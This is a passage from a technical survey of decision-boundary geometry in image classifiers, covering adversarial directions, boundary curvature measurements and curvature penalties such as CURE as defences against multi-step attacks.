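The two measures therefore moved in opposite directions on MNIST. Multi-step training also cut the success rate of FGSM from 91% to 6%, so the network became much harder to fool within its training budget of 0.3 even though its boundary moved closer along random lines. The rise in the optimised attack's distance is small, and a stronger attack might erase it. Even so, distance in random directions is a poor guide to worst-case robustness, because a researcher who used only the random search would have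 concluded that multi-step training made the MNIST network less robust.

The CIFAR-10 search also shows how little random lines can detect. It first checks for errors at 2 units, more than twice the distance at which the optimised attack found them in the normally trained network. The square-root rule gives a distance of about 46 units to the boundary along a typical random line.

Paiton and colleagues later found a flaw in how the MNIST directions were sampled. The procedure clips each pixel to the valid range after adding a perturbation, which can change the perturbation's direction. The effect is large on MNIST because, as Tramèr and colleagues note, over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1. Black pixels can't get darker, so clipping removes every downward change to them. On an entirely black image, two random patterns of equal-sized upward and downward changes would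 be about 90° apart before clipping and about 60° apart after it.

When Paiton and colleagues checked 100 MNIST images, no pair of clipped directions was still exactly orthogonal, so the 1,568 directions did not cover the space evenly. This weakens claims about the whole neighbourhood of an image more than it weakens the comparison between the two networks, because both went through the same procedure.

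Random directions are better for showing how wide a region of errors is once an attack has found it. He et al. designed OptMargin, an attack that looks for an image the network still misclassifies after any of 19 fixed random displacements of 8 units. On the normally trained CIFAR-10 network it always succeeded, at an average distance of 1.13, compared with 0.824 for the ordinary attack. In their tests, a defence that takes a majority vote over 100 randomly displaced copies of an image restored the right answer for 71% of the ordinary adversarial examples but only 5% of the OptMargin ones.

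So the nearest errors were at the edge of a wider region of errors rather than isolated points. A little farther out, the network still misclassified the image after noise was added in most directions. A nearly flat boundary would produce this pattern, because random noise moves an image mostly parallel to the boundary and only slightly back across it.

### Orthogonal directions that lean towards the gradient

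*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) constructs a set of mutually orthogonal perturbations that are all aligned with the gradient as closely as possible. These directions are useful for counting the ways an image can be misclassified, because they differ from each other and are more likely than random directions to cause an error.

They first treat the loss as linear, with gradient $g$. Suppose an error occurs once the loss has risen by $\gamma$. A perturbation $r$ of length $\epsilon$ causes an error if $g \cdot r \ge \gamma$, which means that its cosine with the gradient must be at least

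$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon \|g\|_2}.$$

The squared cosines between the gradient $g$ and any set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1. If $k$ of these directions each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with $g$, then $k\alpha^2 \le 1$, so $k$ is at most $1/\alpha^2$.

This limit can be reached. In a space with $k$ perpendicular axes, the diagonal makes the same angle with every axis, with cosine $1/\sqrt{k}$. Rotating the axes until the diagonal points along $g$ gives the required directions. Each is about 78° from the gradient when $k = 25$ and about 84° when $k = 100$. These would ordinarily count as non-gradient directions, but on CIFAR-10 even the 84° ones have a cosine with the gradient more than five times that of a typical random direction.

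On a linear loss, $\gamma / \|g\|_2$ is simply the distance to the boundary, so the largest possible count is

$$k = \left(\frac{\epsilon}{\|r^*\|_2}\right)^2,$$

rounded down and never more than $d$. The linear classifier with its boundary 0.54 away would have 85 orthogonal adversarial directions at a Euclidean budget of 5. A high count therefore doesn't require the boundary to curve at all. It can simply mean that a flat boundary passes close to the image, and halving the distance quadruples the count.

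Tramèr and colleagues applied the method to MNIST with a Euclidean budget of 5. They found an average of 44 orthogonal adversarial directions per image in a fully connected network, and over 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second, deeper network. They describe these shared directions as a 25-dimensional space of transferable adversarial examples. Random perturbations of length 5 from the span of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%.

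The overlap between two convolutional networks was much smaller. The method found 15 directions on the first, and only about two transferred to the second. The figure of 25 therefore applies to one pair of networks on one simple dataset. Paiton and colleagues also showed that clipping made the MNIST directions non-orthogonal before they reached the network, so the true number of independent directions is uncertain.

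In the same study, Tramèr and colleagues tried to find more directions using curvature. They replaced ReLU with a smooth activation, so that the network's scores had non-zero second derivatives, and looked for the perturbation that most increased a quadratic approximation of the loss. The input Hessian had small entries, and this perturbation pointed almost exactly along the gradient. The best perturbation orthogonal to the gradient caused no error. For this normally trained network, the gradient alone was enough to find the many directions, and second derivatives at the clean image added almost nothing.

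### Counting adversarial directions on ImageNet

The construction above limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, but most attacks on ImageNet use the maximum norm. Tramèr and colleagues extend the construction to that norm in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* by moving every pixel up or down by the full $\epsilon$.

When $k = 4$, for example, the pixels are divided into four equal groups. Each of the four perturbations follows the gradient's sign in three groups and reverses it in the fourth, and each reverses a different group. Any two perturbations therefore have the same sign on half the pixels and opposite signs on the other half, so they are orthogonal. Each follows the gradient's sign on 75% of the pixels and opposes it on 25%, so its net effect is one half, or $1/\sqrt{4}$.

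Larger sets come from regular Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of $+1$ and $-1$ with orthogonal rows that all have the same sum. Tramèr and colleagues use known ones of sizes 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100. They also assign the pixels to groups at random, since some pixels have much larger gradients than others. On average, each perturbation then raises a linear loss by

$$\frac{\epsilon \|g\|_1}{\sqrt{k}},$$

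and they prove that no construction can align all $k$ perturbations more closely with the signed gradient. At $k = 100$, each one follows the gradient's sign on only 55% of the pixels.

They selected 500 correctly classified images and looked for as many orthogonal adversarial perturbations as possible around each, up to 100. They did this for three versions of Inception v3 at budgets of 4, 10 and 16 on the 0–255 scale.

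In the normally trained network, 30% of the images had more than 50 adversarial directions. The single-step-trained network had learned to weaken the attack used in its training. At budgets of 10 and above, the method found no adversarial directions in this network for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the others.

The multi-step attack of Kurakin and colleagues had reduced this network's accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 16. Nearly all of the 80% of images with a count of zero must therefore have had errors within that budget that the method failed to find. The zero counts don't show that single-step training had made most of the images safe.

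It failed because every direction in the set depends on one gradient, computed at the clean image, so a misleading gradient can spoil all of them even though they are orthogonal. A small bump in the loss can turn that gradient almost perpendicular to a dangerous direction $u$. With $k = 1$, the method returns the FGSM perturbation. With larger $k$, each perturbation has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the misleading gradient, and nothing in the construction aligns the rest of it with $u$. In a space with so many dimensions, the perturbation will usually be about as aligned with $u$ as a random direction would be.

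Tramèr and colleagues also give gradient masking as the reason for the zeros. They don't explain the counts of 90 or more, but the square in the counting formula is a plausible reason. On a linear loss, an image whose boundary is at a third of the budget has a count of nine. A count of 90 means that the FGSM perturbation would cause an error at less than a ninth of the budget, or about 1.7 when the budget is 16. For these images, the gradient probably still pointed towards a very close boundary.

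After ensemble adversarial training, which adds perturbations from other networks to the training data, only a small fraction of images had a large set of adversarial directions. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this network is more robust. Its gradient is more informative, which makes the lower count somewhat more trustworthy. But ensemble training had left Inception v3 almost defenceless against white-box attacks, so the small count again left out most of the errors.

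When the method finds 50 directions for an image, the network misclassifies 50 different perturbations of that image. But a count of zero doesn't show that the boundary is far away, because a misleading gradient could also produce it.

Using a direction from a different network avoids the problem. On MNIST, *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* computed an adversarial direction on an undefended network and measured the distance to a second network's boundary in that direction. The undefended network's own boundary was 1.64 away on average. The gap between the two boundaries averaged 0.32 when the second network was also undefended, and 0.63 when it was adversarially trained. The trained network's boundary was therefore at most about 2.3 away on average, well within the budget of 5. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had left the boundary in roughly the same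 place and mainly damaged the gradient attackers use to find it.

A borrowed direction gives only one distance per image, which is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error. To map more of the boundary, Paiton and colleagues search for each orthogonal direction with an optimiser that keeps the pixels within their valid range.

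## In which directions the boundary bends

Distances locate points on the boundary. To find its shape between those points, researchers measure how sharply it bends in each direction. In normally trained networks, the boundary is almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, which attacks use heavily. Multi-step training flattens the boundary, though researchers disagree about whether this makes it simpler.

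### Principal curvatures and the shape operator

At a point on the boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier, 3,071 perpendicular directions run along the surface, and the surface can bend by a different amount in each. The earlier formula for $\kappa(z, v)$ gives the curvature in only one direction at a time. The principal directions summarise the bending across all of them. The first is the direction with the largest curvature, and each later one has the largest curvature among the directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The curvatures in these directions are called the principal curvatures.

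The shape operator $s$ gives the whole set at once. It is a matrix that describes how the unit normal $N$, an arrow of length one at right angles to the surface, tilts as one moves along the surface. For a small step $v$,

$$N(z + v) \approx N(z) - s\,v.$$

The eigenvectors of $s$ are the principal directions and its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. On a flat surface the normal points in the same direction everywhere, so $s$ is zero.

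A sphere of radius $r$ centred on the origin has the inward normal $-z/r$ at the point $z$. A step $v$ in any direction along the surface changes this normal by $-v/r$, so $s\,v = v/r$ and every principal curvature is $1/r$. On a cylinder of radius $r$, the normal tilts for a step around the cylinder but not for a step along its length, so one principal curvature is $1/r$ and the other is zero. The boundaries of trained networks are more like the cylinder, with thousands of nearly flat directions and a few curved ones.

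### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, computed the principal curvatures of the decision boundary for two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, trained normally on CIFAR-10. They measured the curvatures at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 validation images. On average, the large majority were close to zero. The rest included both positive and negative curvatures, with a bias towards negative values.

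Different images turned out to share the curved directions. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions near 100 training images and extracted the patterns that recurred most strongly. For each recurring direction $u_i$, they then compared the curvature near 1,000 new images with the curvature in random directions $v$:

$$\rho_i(z) = \frac{|u_i^\top P H_F P u_i|}{\mathbb{E}_v\,|v^\top P H_F P v|},$$

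where $P$ removes any component along the normal. The ratio was well above 1 for the leading directions, so the boundary near unfamiliar images curved in the same directions. The leading patterns looked like small patches of stripes.

The first 200 shared directions span a subspace $S$. Noise inside $S$ changed LeNet's predictions much more often than noise of the same size perpendicular to it. The next table shows how much of each kind of perturbation lies in $S$, as a share of its Euclidean length.

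| Perturbation | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Gradient of the image itself, as in a slight shift | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Since $S$ has 200 of the 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation would have $\sqrt{200/3072} \approx 0.25$ of its length in $S$. Adversarial perturbations have 0.64, far more than chance predicts, but that is only 41% of their squared length. The curved directions are therefore especially vulnerable, though they do not account for the whole attack.

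The principal directions overlap with attacks because $S$ pools directions from many images. At any single image the two are perpendicular, since the shortest adversarial perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle and the principal directions run along it. But where the boundary curves, its normal tilts towards the curved direction, so a direction that runs along the boundary near one image can point straight at it near another.

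Mixup trains a network on blends of two images in the hope of smoothing its boundaries. Jetley, Lord and Torr note in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) that it improves resistance to single-step attacks but not to iterative ones. The low figure for differences between images may help explain this, because blending smooths the network along lines between images, and those lines overlap with $S$ even less than random directions do.

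Paiton and colleagues question the curvature formulas used in this research because two earlier ones give the wrong average curvature for a sphere. One formula computes curvatures in all $n$ input dimensions instead of the surface's $n - 1$, which adds a spurious zero curvature along the normal. The errors they list for it equal $1/(nr)$, where $r$ is the sphere's radius. That one zero would produce the same error, so the formula's other curvatures were correct.

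The second formula subtracts the gradient's direction without first scaling the gradient to length one, and its errors on the sphere reach 150,000. Fawzi and colleagues also print this formula, although they call it a projection, which would require the scaling. If their code omitted the scaling, the largest and smallest curvatures could be badly wrong. But the mistake changes the matrix only by a term of rank two, so every other curvature would still lie between the correct values one place above and below it in the ranking, and the finding that most directions are flat would still hold.

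### What the curved directions do for accuracy

Jetley and colleagues found that a network needs its most vulnerable directions to classify ordinary images. For each class, they pushed images of other classes to that class's boundary, averaged the curvature matrices there, and ranked the input directions by average curvature.

Moving along a curved direction can cause an error even though it starts out parallel to the boundary. Suppose that an image is a distance $D$ from the boundary, which curls round the image with radius $R$. Moving sideways from the image reaches the boundary after a distance

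$$t = \sqrt{2RD - D^2}.$$

Suppose an image is at distance $D = 0.1$ from a boundary that curves around it with radius $R$. The image reaches the boundary after moving sideways by 0.44 when $R = 1$ and by about 4.5 when $R = 100$. If the boundary is flat, sideways movement never reaches it. If the boundary curves the other way, sideways movement takes the image further from it, but an image on the other side would cross by moving sideways.

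As this picture predicts, moving images along positively curved directions pushed them into the class in question, moving them along negatively curved directions pushed them out of it, and moving them along flat directions had almost no effect. In a NiN trained on CIFAR-10, the most positively curved pattern for "frog" looks like stray gashes, and adding or subtracting it made the network classify birds as frogs. The class scores also changed in much the same way from image to image, which explains how a single perturbation can fool a network on many images.

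Jetley and colleagues then kept only each image's components in a chosen set of directions. Keeping a relatively small number of the most curved directions often brought accuracy close to normal, while the flattest directions contributed very little. FGSM and DeepFool perturbations were concentrated in the same directions that the networks relied on for accuracy.

These directions could also be found without measuring curvature. Computing a DeepFool perturbation for each of many images and extracting the patterns that recurred gave almost the same relation between directions and accuracy. In a normally trained network, then, a curved direction that looks unrelated to the gradient at one image is often close to the gradient at another.

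If accuracy and vulnerability share the same directions, removing some of them should reduce both. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, by shrinking each image from 227 to 100 pixels on a side and enlarging it again. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%, and the share of images on which DeepFool's original perturbations fooled the network fell from 100% to 41.7%. But the resizing weakened the perturbations more than it protected the network. Making them ten times larger raised the share to 88.3%, even though they were still only about 1.5% as long as the images.

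They conclude that suppressing the vulnerable directions makes a network more robust but less accurate. Their evidence comes from networks trained normally, and normal training does not favour safer features. Multi-step training lets a network change which features it uses, and it can give much more robustness for the accuracy lost. Paiton and colleagues compare two ResNet-50 networks, and the one with multi-step training is 4.4 points less accurate on clean images but has a boundary several times farther away.

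### Fifty perpendicular directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues map the boundary around individual images instead of pooling directions across them. They chose 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all their networks classified correctly. For each image they searched for the shortest perturbation $\delta_1$ that changes the label, then the shortest one $\delta_2$ perpendicular to it, and continued until they had 50. Each search solves

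$$\min_{\delta_m} \; \frac{1}{L(x + \delta_m)} + c\,\|\delta_m\|_2,$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class and $c$ sets the penalty on length. The result must be misclassified, have valid pixel values, and be perpendicular to every earlier perturbation.

The search greedily fixes each direction before looking for the next, and the optimiser may miss a shorter perturbation, so the distances are upper bounds. Unlike the ImageNet counts of Tramèr and colleagues, the search doesn't depend on the gradient at the clean image, so one misleading gradient cannot distort all the results.

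Finding many perpendicular adversarial directions is also stronger evidence of a curved boundary in the greedy search than in Tramèr's construction. Tramèr's construction can find many of them on one flat boundary because each direction leans partly towards the gradient. In the greedy search, the first direction is the normal of a flat boundary, so any later direction perpendicular to it runs parallel to that boundary and never crosses it. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine boundaries around each image, so an exact search would find at most nine directions, apart from the effects of pixel limits. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every image. The later ones suggest that the boundary bends, though a search that slightly missed the nearest point would also leave more directions to find.

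The next table gives accuracy along the first and tenth directions for two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial examples with a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

| Length of perturbation | Normal, 1st direction | Normal, 10th direction | Multi-step-trained, 1st direction | Multi-step-trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
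| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.40% | 87.20% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

These percentages are less precise than they look, because each is the number of images out of 100 that survived, multiplied by the network's accuracy on the full test set. At a length of 0.25, the normally trained network's 1.91% comes from 2 images and its 10.48% from 11. At a length of 1, the multi-step-trained network's 36.33% comes from 40 images and its 73.57% from 81.

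The normally trained network had nearby errors in many perpendicular directions. Within a length of 0.5, all ten directions produced an error for every image. For the multi-step-trained network, whose training budget was also 0.5, the first direction produced an error within that length for 28 images, the second for seven and the tenth for four. For most of the images still vulnerable within the budget, the search therefore found an error in one direction but in no second direction perpendicular to it. Multi-step training had removed nearby errors in many directions, as one would expect if it protects against attacks that change direction.

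To test whether errors in perpendicular directions were isolated spikes, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within the subspace that each set of perturbations spans and measured the distance to the boundary along each. The distances grew smoothly and slowly as they added dimensions, and varied little between the original directions, although the boundary was occasionally much farther away between two of them. The multi-step-trained network's distances varied less relative to their size. Paiton and colleagues take these results as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or come from sharp protrusions of the boundary.

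The reported distances are based only on boundary points with valid pixel values, which covered as few as 40% of the sampled directions for the normally trained network and 60% for the other. If the boundary tends to be farther away in the excluded directions, these distances are somewhat too short.

Results on MNIST were also less uniform. At a length of 2, the normally trained network had an accuracy of 1.8% in the first direction and 93.6% in the tenth, so its nearby errors covered far fewer perpendicular directions. The optimiser found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images, partly because many pixels are already at their minimum or maximum value.

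### Curvature in random and adversarial subspaces

For the curvature measurements, Paiton and colleagues used 50 of the CIFAR-10 images and the first ten directions for each. They replaced ReLU with ELU, a smooth activation function, so that second derivatives exist everywhere. They then computed the shape operator at each boundary point and restricted it to a chosen subspace:

$$s_{\text{sub}} = P\,s\,P^\top,$$

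where the rows of $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The eigenvalues of $s_{\text{sub}}$ show how much the boundary bends within those directions alone.

The boundary bent much more within subspaces that the adversarial search found than within random ones. Multi-step training flattened it, and the two networks differed less in random subspaces than in adversarial ones, probably because random subspaces contain so little of the strongly curved directions. Two boundaries can therefore look almost equally flat in random directions but differ greatly in the directions that an attack uses.

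The boundary was more curved at points an attack had reached than at points on the line between two test images. Multi-step training flattened the boundary at both kinds of points, but it had more effect close to the images.

Near clean images, the normally trained network's curvature was negative on average, as Fawzi and colleagues had found. In the sign convention of Paiton and colleagues, negative curvature means that the boundary bends away from the image on either side of the measured point. Geometry may account for some of this bias. A boundary can bend away from an image with any curvature, but if it bends towards the image, its radius of curvature at the nearest point must be at least its distance from the image. Otherwise another part of the boundary would be nearer. Positive curvature therefore cannot exceed 10 at a distance of 0.1, or 1.25 at a distance of 0.8.

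Moving the boundary away from an image therefore forces some flattening. But the limit applies only to positive curvature, so it does not explain why strongly negative curvature also shrank. Scaling up all distances eightfold would also cut every curvature to an eighth without changing the boundary's shape, so it helps to compare curvature relative to distance.

Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, makes such a comparison using only the labels a classifier returns. As an attack moves along the boundary towards the image, Sun fits a circle to the boundary in a two-dimensional slice and sets the current distance to 1 before computing the circle's curvature. The next table gives typical values for four ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, converted from Sun's average logarithms, at two ranges of Euclidean distance from the original image.

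| Training | Distance 30–40 | Distance 70–80 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 26 | 31 |
| Single-step with a random start | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| Multi-step, first model | 2.2 | 10.6 |
| Multi-step, second model | 1.2 | 8.2 |

The single-step-trained model, from Wong and colleagues, had a boundary about as flat as those of the multi-step-trained models. This suggests that single-step training can flatten the boundary when it succeeds. The result is weak evidence about networks that have undergone catastrophic overfitting, because Sun selected this model for its robustness.

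These distances also far exceed the usual perturbation budgets. Changing every pixel value of an ImageNet picture by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of only about 12. The measured curvature also depends on which boundary the attack reaches. At a distance of 30–40, the normal network's typical curvature was 26 on the boundary with a chosen target class and only 0.4 when the attack could aim for any other class.

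Paiton and colleagues stay much closer to the images, but they did not test any model trained with single-step attacks. Their CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 results compare one network of each kind at one training budget, and the curvature tests use networks with smooth activations. They repeated the distance tests on a larger network, WideResNet-70-16, and the curvature tests with ten images and eight directions. The pattern was the same, and the training method mattered more than the architecture. Running their search on a network before and after catastrophic overfitting would show whether nearby errors spread into many perpendicular directions or stay close to a single line.

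No good measurements of boundary curvature by direction seem to exist for transformers or language models. In the nearest work, *Decision Potential Surface*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that a language model's surface looks smoother and flatter after safety training, but they judge this from two-dimensional plots of how strongly the model prefers its most likely answer to the second most likely.

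### Whether robust boundaries are simpler or more complex

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, reach the apparently opposite conclusion that robust networks learn more complex boundaries. They define complexity as the number of flat pieces needed to build the boundary, and infer it from predictions at specially chosen points.

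For each training image, a weighted average of its 3,072 nearest neighbours from another class is computed, with the weights chosen to bring the average as close to the image as possible. If a flat boundary has all the neighbours on one side, every weighted average of them is on that side too. So if a classifier labels the neighbours correctly but gives the averaged point the original image's class, its boundary must bend.

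On CIFAR-10, 132 of these averaged points were close enough to the original image to matter for robust training. Kienitz and colleagues compared 13 robust networks with normally trained versions of the same architectures. In the four pairs they report, the robust networks assigned the original class to 79–94% of the points, and the normal ones to 50–62%. They conclude that the robust boundaries bend around more of these points and so need more flat pieces.

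This result is compatible with low curvature, because a boundary can have many pieces that meet at shallow angles. A regular polygon with 100 sides turns by 3.6° at each corner, while a square turns by 90°. The polygon is more complex by Kienitz and colleagues' count, but it bends more gently at each corner. A robust boundary could likewise curve gently around many images, while a normal one has fewer but sharper bends.

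The studies also cover different distances. The nearest of the averaged points on CIFAR-10 is 0.578 from its image, beyond the training budget of 0.5 in the study by Paiton and colleagues, so the argument about averages doesn't require any extra pieces within that budget. Kienitz and colleagues also don't count the pieces directly, so a normal boundary could have many more bends away from their 132 points. Curvature near the image is more relevant to why multi-step attacks succeed, since it affects how far an attack must turn within its budget.

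A third approach measures the area of the boundary near the training images. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, sample random points near these images and count how many lie within a very small distance $\epsilon$ of the boundary. The region within $\epsilon$ of a surface has a volume of about $2\epsilon$ times the surface's area, so the count indicates the area.

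They varied dropout, which switches off random units during training, in networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. In convolutional networks, the amount of boundary near the training images was lowest at or just before the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. The amount of boundary midway between classes tended to rise with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern.

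Burfitt and colleagues did not train on adversarial examples or test robustness, so the link to multi-step attacks is unknown. They used FGSM to decide whether a sampled point was close to the boundary. If a network trained with single-step attacks has misleading gradients, FGSM could miss a boundary that is very close, and the network would appear to have less boundary than it does.

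## Training for low curvature and what it does to multi-step attacks

Networks that resist PGD have flatter losses and decision boundaries than normally trained ones, but the flatness could be a by-product of whatever makes them robust. One test is to add a curvature penalty to the training loss and then attack the network with PGD. Several such penalties give most of the robustness of multi-step adversarial training. But they usually reduce the slope of the loss as well as its curvature, and experiments that separate the two effects suggest that at small perturbation budgets, most of the gain in robustness comes from the gentler slope.

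### How adversarial fine-tuning changes the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first measured how training on adversarial examples changes curvature. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on clean images and trained it further on adversarial examples made with DeepFool, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They started from a trained network so that they could attribute the changes to the adversarial examples, since two separate training runs could have differed for other reasons.

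They computed the eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 random test images and averaged the sorted lists. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the few large eigenvalues. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison on CIFAR-100, in which the largest absolute eigenvalue averaged 6,062 after normal training and 501 after multi-step training.

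The next table gives the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at a budget of 4/255 under four attacks.

| Attack | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool (maximum norm) | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| 7-step PGD | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| 20-step PGD | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out the seeming paradox that the fine-tuned network is much harder to fool, yet a simple attack on it works almost as well as an elaborate one.

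Fine-tuning also moved the most curved direction closer to the gradient. The average absolute cosine between them rose from 0.43 to 0.90, equivalent to the angle falling from about 65° to about 26°. Curvature along the gradient does not change the gradient's direction, so the strongest curvature left after fine-tuning did less to turn the attack. This helps explain why extra steps gained so little.

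### How curvature limits the distance to an error

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove bounds on the smallest perturbation $r^*$ that causes an error, assuming that the loss is quadratic near the image. Let $c$ be the rise in loss needed for an error, $g$ the gradient, $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and $u$ its eigenvector. Along a line with slope $a$ and curvature $\nu$, the loss rises by $c$ after a distance

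$$D(a) = \frac{\sqrt{a^2+2\nu c}-a}{\nu}.$$

This distance shrinks as the slope grows, and the bounds are

$$D(\|g\|) \le \|r^*\| \le D(|g^\top u|).$$

The lower bound describes the worst case, in which the steepest slope and the strongest curvature are in the same direction. The upper bound is the distance an attacker must move along $u$ to cause an error. When the gradient is parallel to $u$, the two bounds are equal.

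In the earlier example with two directions, the gradient has norm 1, the curvature is 6 and the classifier errs once the loss has risen by 2. The lower bound is $(\sqrt{25}-1)/6 \approx 0.667$. The gradient is perpendicular to $u$, so the upper bound is $D(0) = \sqrt{2c/\nu} \approx 0.816$. The true distance, 0.799, is slightly below the upper bound because the smallest perturbation that causes an error has a small component along the gradient. Without curvature, the distance would be 2.

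Both bounds grow as $\nu$ falls, but how much they grow depends on the gradient. If the gradient in the example were 10, the lower bound would be 0.189 with a curvature of 6, and the distance would be 0.2 with no curvature. Removing all the curvature could then move the nearest error less than 6% further away. A curvature penalty should help most when the loss is nearly level at the image and bends sharply nearby.

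### Penalising curvature along the gradient

To test whether low curvature causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed a penalty called CURE (curvature regularization). They aimed to reduce the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$, which penalises large curvature of either sign. This sum equals the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ over random vectors $z$ whose entries follow a standard normal distribution.

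Each value of $Hz$ requires another gradient, and a good estimate of the average requires many directions. Since only a few eigenvalues are large, they replaced the random directions with one that tends to be strongly curved, the sign of the gradient scaled to length one:

$$z = \frac{\text{sign}(\nabla \ell(x))}{\|\text{sign}(\nabla \ell(x))\|_2}, \qquad R = \|\nabla \ell(x+hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\|^2.$$

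Each training step computes the gradient at the clean image, moves a distance $h$ along its sign and computes the gradient again. It then adds a multiple of $R$ to the loss on the clean image and updates the weights. Unlike adversarial training, this does not directly minimize the loss on perturbed images. Using the gradient itself instead of its sign gave almost identical results.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned normally trained networks for 20 epochs, raising the step length $h$ from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. A Euclidean step of 1.5 changes each of the 3,072 pixel values by 0.027. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 7/255, close to the usual attack budget. The paper states a 0–255 scale, on which the step would be far smaller. The penalty requires two gradients per image, compared with about ten for a strong multi-step attack.

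The next table gives the results on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network and test images | Normal training | CURE | Multi-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN, CURE raised robust accuracy against ten-step PGD with a budget of 12/255 from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap comes from curvature that a quadratic model doesn't capture, or from settings they had not fully tuned.

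A gradient penalty could also work by making gradients useless to attackers. Two attacks on the WideResNet tested for this. PGD, run for 40 and 100 steps, lowered its accuracy only to 41.1%. SPSA, which needs no gradients because it estimates the slope from loss values at random nearby points, was weaker and left accuracy at 44.5%, so gradients were still helping the attacker. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, later attacked a published CURE network towards every wrong class in turn, with 200 steps from each of 20 random starts. The network kept 37.6% accuracy, so most of its robustness was real.

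### Why curvature also fell in other directions

CURE penalises the change in the gradient along only one direction per image. During fine-tuning, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also estimated the total curvature at 1,000 images, using 100 random directions for each. This estimate fell along with the penalty, while accuracy under PGD rose.

The mathematics does not guarantee this, since in the example with two directions the penalty is zero however strongly the loss curves along $r_2$. Unlike in the example, the gradient of a real network usually overlaps with the most curved direction, as the cosine of 0.43 indicates. Fawzi et al. and Jetley et al. also found that different images share curved directions, so CURE can penalise a direction at one image even if it misses that direction at another.

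The gradient direction differs from image to image, but the same weights produce the curvature for all images, so training can smooth many non-gradient directions without searching for them. As a result, curvature fell in both gradient and non-gradient directions under CURE, so we cannot tell from its results which kind mattered for robustness. A penalty that lowered curvature only perpendicular to each image's gradient would better test whether the non-gradient directions matter.

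### Penalising the largest departure from linearity

Qin and colleagues looked for the worst departure from linearity anywhere in the box. Their measure is

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)\big|,$$

the largest error that an attacker would make by predicting the loss from the gradient at the clean image. They estimated it with 50 steps of PGD that maximise this error instead of the loss. In the example with two directions, $\gamma$ is 3 at a Euclidean budget of 1, and the largest error occurs on the $r_2$ axis, which CURE would miss.

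In WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255, $\gamma$ was about 10 when the training attack took one or two steps. It was about 0.1 when the attack took four or more, which means the loss was nearly linear. Under the strongest attack, the networks trained with one or two steps had 0.0% accuracy. Training with more than four steps added little, as accuracy was 45.9% with 4 steps, 46.0% with 8 and 46.1% with 16.

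Two-step training failed here, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion's two-step networks reached 48.4% at the same budget. Step size may explain the difference. Qin and colleagues use steps of 0.1 elsewhere in their paper, while the box is only $16/255 \approx 0.063$ wide. If they used the same setting here, each step could cross the whole box, like the 16/255 step that made random-start training collapse.

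A small $\gamma$ limits the damage from any attack, because for every $\delta$ in the box

$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \le |\delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x).$$

The first term is the slope's contribution, so a steep loss could be perfectly linear and still unsafe. With cross-entropy, however, a small $\gamma$ limits the slope too. Qin and colleagues prove that

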